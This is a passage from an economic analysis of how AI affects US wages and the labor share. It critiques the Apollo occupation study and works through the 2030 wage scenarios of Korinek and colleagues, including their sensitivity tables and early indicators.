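| Prices of what businesses produce | 2.0 | 2.4 | 4.7 |
| Labor share | 0.4 | −0.2 | −3.3 |

Growth in real compensation, which includes benefits, dropped by two percentage points between 2025 and the year to mid-2026. Smaller raises account for about half of the drop and faster inflation for the other half.

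Compensation then recovered slightly, and in the third quarter of 2026 it was 0.7 percent higher after inflation than a year earlier, according to the December edition of *Productivity and Costs*. But average hourly earnings, which exclude benefits, were 0.7 percent lower after inflation in September than a year before (Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Real average hourly earnings decreased 0.7 percent*). A chart in Chinn's *Real Weekly Earnings Down in Q3* (2026) shows that the median worker's real weekly earnings also fell. The median is the better guide to a typical worker's earnings because large raises at the top can pull up an average. Employers still added 165,000 jobs in October, and unemployment was 4.1 percent (EconoTimes' *U.S. Wage Growth Reaches 3.1% as October CPI Rises 0.4%* (2026)).

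### The record low in the labor share

The labor share fell from 52.8 percent in the second quarter of 2026 to 52.7 percent in the third, the lowest since the series began in 1947. It was 63.9 percent in early 2000 (Crosby 2026, *A new low for American workers*). The Bureau's index numbers imply that it was about 54.5 percent in 2024, so roughly nine of the eleven points were lost before AI was widely used at work. GDN Online, a news site, attributes the long decline partly to weaker unions and globalization.

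AI is also a doubtful explanation for the latest drop. About 70 percent of the fall in the year to mid-2026 came in the first half of 2026, when output per hour grew at annual rates of only 0.6 and 1.2 percent. If automation had caused the fall, output per hour should have grown quickly. Instead, businesses raised prices at annual rates of 4.7 and 7.4 percent, much faster than their labor costs rose. A jump in fuel prices could have this effect, because oil companies employ few people and keep most of the gain. Companies in general could also have widened their profit margins.

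The third quarter looks more consistent with automation, since output per hour grew at an annual rate of 4.9 percent, the fastest since 2020. Over the whole year, however, it grew by 2.4 percent, close to the average of 2.2 percent since 1947. A single quarter is weak evidence because these figures swing widely and the Bureau often revises them.

### Pay in occupations that use AI

Economists try to isolate the effect of AI by comparing occupations that use it heavily, which they call exposed, with occupations that hardly use it. Anthropic economists Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory scored each occupation by how much of its working time goes to tasks for which people use the company's Claude models. They found no detectable rise in unemployment among highly exposed workers since late 2022, according to a summary by Digital Applied (2026), a technology vendor.

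The same summary reports that Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found no significant effect of AI tools on wages or hours in a Danish study of 25,000 employees and 7,000 workplaces in 2023 and 2024. The size of the study makes a large early effect in Denmark unlikely, but the data end before companies began using AI agents widely.

Both results could miss effects on young people. Labor statistics assign unemployed people to the occupation of their last job, so a graduate whom no firm has hired does not count as an unemployed programmer or accountant. Starting pay should change sooner than the pay of existing staff. Korinek and colleagues cite evidence that employers reset base pay about once a year and rarely cut it, while the pay of new hires moves almost one for one with productivity. They describe the evidence on starting pay in exposed occupations as mixed.

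One study did find a large effect on pay. Edlich and Slok (2026), in *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, written for the investment firm Apollo Global Management, studied 321 American occupations between 2015 and 2025. They counted an occupation as highly exposed if it scored at least 0.5 on an index of how people use Claude, and compared the change in pay after 2023 in these occupations with the change in the others. They allowed for permanent differences between occupations and for events that affected all of them in the same year.

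They report a 6.7 percent decline in real wage growth in the exposed occupations and no detectable change in employment. The decline was 24.3 percent for service workers and 10.7 percent for the lowest-paid quarter of occupations, with no significant effect among top earners. They conclude that firms are keeping the gains from AI by holding down pay instead of cutting jobs.

Edlich and Slok seem to use "a 6.7 percent decline in wage growth" to mean that pay is 6.7 percent lower than it would have been. They estimate that 5.8 million workers lose $28 billion a year, which is about $4,800 each, or 6.7 percent of a $72,000 salary. If the growth rate itself had fallen by 6.7 percent, workers would lose very little, since a 2 percent raise would become a 1.87 percent raise.

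A loss of that size is hard to reconcile with steady employment. Hourly compensation at American businesses rose by about 5 percent a year in 2024 and 2025. For pay to fall 6.7 percent behind in two years, employers in the exposed occupations would have had to hold raises to about 1.5 percent a year, even though the data show no sign that they needed fewer workers. Employers with a lot of power over pay could do this, but the study has no direct evidence that these employers had it.

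The workers who lost most are also not the heaviest users of AI. Massenkoff and McCrory's measure of AI exposure averages 0.22 in management, professional, sales and office jobs and 0.01 in all others. Pay in low-wage jobs had risen unusually fast during the labor shortages after the pandemic. If the exposed low-wage occupations were among those that gained most in those years, a return to normal after 2023 would look like an effect of AI.

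The measure of exposure also has problems. Edlich and Slok cite a survey by Alexander Bick and his colleagues, who found that records of chatbot conversations overstate use for generic tasks such as editing and programming. Existing measures explain only about half of the differences in adoption between workers. Edlich and Slok infer that their estimate is conservative, because the index misses some AI use. That inference holds if the errors are random, but not if the occupations the index marks as exposed tend to be ones whose pay was slowing for other reasons.

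The 321 occupations are split into exposed and unexposed groups, and then by pay level or type of work, so the 24.3 percent figure for service workers may depend on only a few occupations. This makes it the least reliable of the three figures.

### What a gap between occupations leaves open

Even a perfect comparison of exposed and unexposed occupations would not show how the average wage changed. Suppose 40 exposed workers and 60 others all earn 50 before AI arrives.

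| | Exposed workers | Other workers | Gap | Average wage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 50 | 50 | 0% | 50 |
| Outcome A | 48 | 52 | 7.7% | 50.4 |
| Outcome B | 45 | 48.75 | 7.7% | 47.25 |

In outcome A, cheaper office work makes customers richer, and they spend more on what the other workers produce. In outcome B, displaced office workers compete for the other jobs and lower pay there too. Comparing the two groups gives the same gap in both outcomes, because the method removes any change that the groups share.

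The 5.8 million workers in the Apollo study are less than 4 percent of employed Americans. If their pay fell by 6.7 percent and nobody else's changed, the average wage would fall by about a quarter of a percent. A gain of about a quarter of a percent for everyone else would cancel the loss. If workers could change occupations instantly, pay would rise or fall by the same amount in every occupation, so the study's comparison would show a gap of zero even if AI had lowered wages.

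A pay gap between occupations also can't show that a loss is permanent, because people leave occupations where pay has fallen behind and fewer young people enter them, which tends to close the gap. The data cover only about three years, too few to tell whether a loss is permanent. The average British wage once stagnated for about thirty years before it recovered.

### From AI capability to wages

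To estimate the effect on the average wage, economists need a model of the whole economy. In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, which Anthropic's research institute published in September 2026, Korinek and colleagues divide workers into two groups. Cognitive workers, who have management, professional, sales and office jobs, make up 62 percent of employment, and AI can do some of their tasks. AI cannot do the tasks of the second group, which includes electricians, cooks and drivers.

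The forecast effect on wages depends mainly on assumptions about how many tasks AI can do, how often people use it for them and how much it saves each time. It also depends on how much of the work AI does without a person, how many new tasks people take on, and how easily displaced workers find other jobs. In the middle, "substantial" scenario, AI can do 30 percent of the economy's tasks, weighted by pay, by the start of 2030. People use it for 40 percent of those, so it does or assists with 12 percent of all tasks and cuts the cost of each by 36 percent.

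AI saves about 5.5 percent of the wage bill. If the cost of capital stayed the same, workers would receive the whole saving, as Caselli and Manning proved, and the wage would rise by about 5.5 percent. But companies need more data centers and other equipment, which raises the yearly cost of using capital by 4.6 percent. Capital receives 40 percent of income and labor 60 percent, so each 1 percent rise in that cost lowers the wage by about two thirds of a percent. The higher cost of capital therefore lowers the wage by about 3 percent, leaving it about 2 percent higher than without AI.

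The labor share depends more on how many tasks people lose. AI does three quarters of its 12 percent of tasks without a worker, which is 9 percent of all tasks. People take up one new task for every four they lose, so the net loss is 6.75 percent of all tasks. Reducing a labor share of 60 percent by the same proportion gives about 56 percent.

In the model, unemployment rises because wages adjust slowly and workers are slow to move between types of work. Each year, cognitive workers' pay moves halfway to the level at which everyone would have a job. Meanwhile, firms lay off the workers they do not want to employ at the current wage. Most of them must find non-cognitive work, where they search at a disadvantage. In normal times, only about one in five unemployed cognitive workers who find a job moves to non-cognitive work. The share is 28 percent for sales and office workers but only 10 percent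 for managers and professionals.

### Three scenarios for 2030

The three scenarios differ in how far AI advances and how disruptive it is. In the table, "without AI" means a path on which the economy grows 2 percent a year.

| At the start of 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks that AI does or assists with | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Cost saving on each task | 26% | 36% | 55% |
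| Share of AI's work done without a worker | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks per automated task | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Output compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Average wage compared with no AI | +0.7% | +2.1% | +9.7% |
| Cognitive wage compared with no AI | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Other wages compared with no AI | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Labor share | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
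| Unemployment | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| Unemployment, cognitive workers | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |

In the modest scenario of Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, AI matters about as much as the internet did. In the substantial scenario, the labor share falls almost as far in four years as it did in the four decades after 1980. In the extreme scenario, output is growing by 15 percent a year by the end of the period. Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to the scenarios, and McCrory, a co-author, told Axios for *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026) that the outcome is not predetermined.

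The 9.7 percent rise in the extreme scenario overstates workers' gains because it counts only people with jobs. If the unemployed count as earning nothing, average pay rises by only 0.5 percent. Almost all the extra output goes to the owners of capital, whose income is 81 percent higher than without AI. Cognitive workers together earn 31 percent less. A transfer of about 9 percent of national output, roughly the size of Social Security and Medicare combined, would make up their loss.

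The scenarios also suggest that the Apollo estimate is too large. In the substantial scenario, cognitive pay is about 6 percent lower relative to other pay by 2030, when AI helps with 12 percent of tasks. Korinek and colleagues put the share in mid-2026 at 1.4 percent. Edlich and Slok looked only at the most exposed occupations, which should lose more than the average cognitive job, but they found a larger gap at a much earlier stage.

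### How much the results depend on capital

The gain in the average wage depends on how much the capital stock grows when the yearly cost of using capital rises, which nobody has measured well. Korinek and colleagues assume that the capital stock grows by 3 percent by 2030 for every 1 percent rise in that cost. They chose 3 because it is half the long-run figure of Moll and his co-authors.

| Extra capital for each 1% rise in its cost | Substantial | Extreme |
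|---|---|---|
| 1% | −1.6% | −9.2% |
| 3% | +2.1% | +9.7% |
| 6% | +3.7% | +18.3% |
| Unlimited | +5.6% | +30.1% |

The outcome of the extreme scenario can therefore range from a large loss to a large gain for the same AI capabilities. Korinek and colleagues concede that 3 is more than five years of saving at past rates would supply, but argue that companies can raise money worldwide for computing equipment and build it in a year or two. The memory chip shortage, which may last until 2028 or later, suggests that this is optimistic.

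The worst case for workers combines scarce capital with AI that replaces people but saves little. If AI advances as in the substantial scenario, is as disruptive as in the extreme one, and capital responds by only 1 percent, output is still 7.2 percent higher than without AI. But total labor income falls by 4.3 percent of output, and compensating cognitive workers would take 84 percent of the gain.

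How quickly pay adjusts determines whether cognitive workers lose mainly wages or jobs. In the extreme scenario, if pay adjusts at once, the cognitive wage falls by 42 percent and total unemployment is only 3.1 percent. If only a tenth of the adjustment happens each year, the cognitive wage ends 2.8 percent higher than without AI but unemployment reaches 15.2 percent, so pay alone would not show the harm to these workers.

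The model leaves out several ways in which workers could do worse. In the model, people who change occupation immediately earn the full wage of the new one, although displaced workers typically lose 10 to 20 percent of their pay when they find another job. Nor do unemployed people in the model cut their spending in a way that makes others lose their jobs. On the other hand, faster research adds little to wages by 2030 because the model does not let it speed up automation or the savings from AI. Even in the extreme scenario, technology outside AI ends up only 0.6 percent better.

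### Early readings that would separate the scenarios

The scenarios start from the same conditions in mid-2026 and differ mostly after 2027. The next table shows what to look for before then. The dates in its first three rows follow from the S-shaped curves that Korinek and colleagues use for the spread of AI, and the months come from the scale they use in a survey.

| | Mid-2026 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
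|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks with AI, mid-2027 | 1.4% | 1.9% | 2.8% | 4.5% |
| Tasks with AI, start of 2028 | | 2.2% | 3.9% | 7.5% |
| Tasks with AI, start of 2030 | | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| AI's work done without a worker | 50–75% | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| Months for a displaced worker to find a job in a new occupation | 3 | 3 | 6 | 13 |

The share of tasks done with AI is the most useful early indicator, because by mid-2027 it should be more than twice as high in the extreme scenario as in the modest one. However, it is hard to measure. In late 2025, 18 percent of American firms used AI, but most used it for only a few tasks, so the share of tasks was lower, and Korinek and colleagues had to guess by how much. Repeating the same survey every few months would at least show how fast AI use is changing.

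The amount saved per task is just as uncertain. Field trials and data from leading firms suggest a cost saving of 26 to 36 percent, but an estimate based on conversations with Claude implies that people finish some tasks about five times as fast. If savings of that size were typical, even the extreme scenario would underestimate output. Larger savings would also help wages.

The labor share is a poor early signal. In the substantial scenario, the model's approximate formulas imply that it falls by only about 1.2 points by the start of 2028. The share published by the Bureau of Labor Statistics fell by 0.9 points in the second quarter of 2026 alone, while productivity was growing slowly. The levels are not comparable, because the model starts from 60 percent and the Bureau uses a narrower measure that is already below 53 percent.

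Economists would learn more from unemployment among cognitive workers if they also looked at pay in other occupations. A recession lowers demand for most kinds of work. In the scenarios, AI lowers demand for office workers but raises it for builders, cooks and nurses' aides, whose pay should therefore grow faster than before. If office workers lost jobs while pay elsewhere also slowed, a recession or a shortage of capital would be a better explanation than the scenarios in the table.

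Public opinion is too divided to help choose between the scenarios. In August 2026, Korinek and colleagues asked 10,980 American adults what they expected of AI. When put into the model, the typical answers imply an average wage 2.6 percent higher than without AI, close to the substantial scenario. But about 30 percent expected AI to save no time on the tasks it suits, and 49 percent expected it to at least halve the time.

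Even if wages rise until 2030, automation could still lower them permanently later. In these scenarios, AI does at most half of today's cognitive work and none of the physical work, so workers stay scarce in many jobs. In one of Korinek and Suh's simulations, wages rise for years and then collapse as machines come close to automating the last tasks that only people can do.
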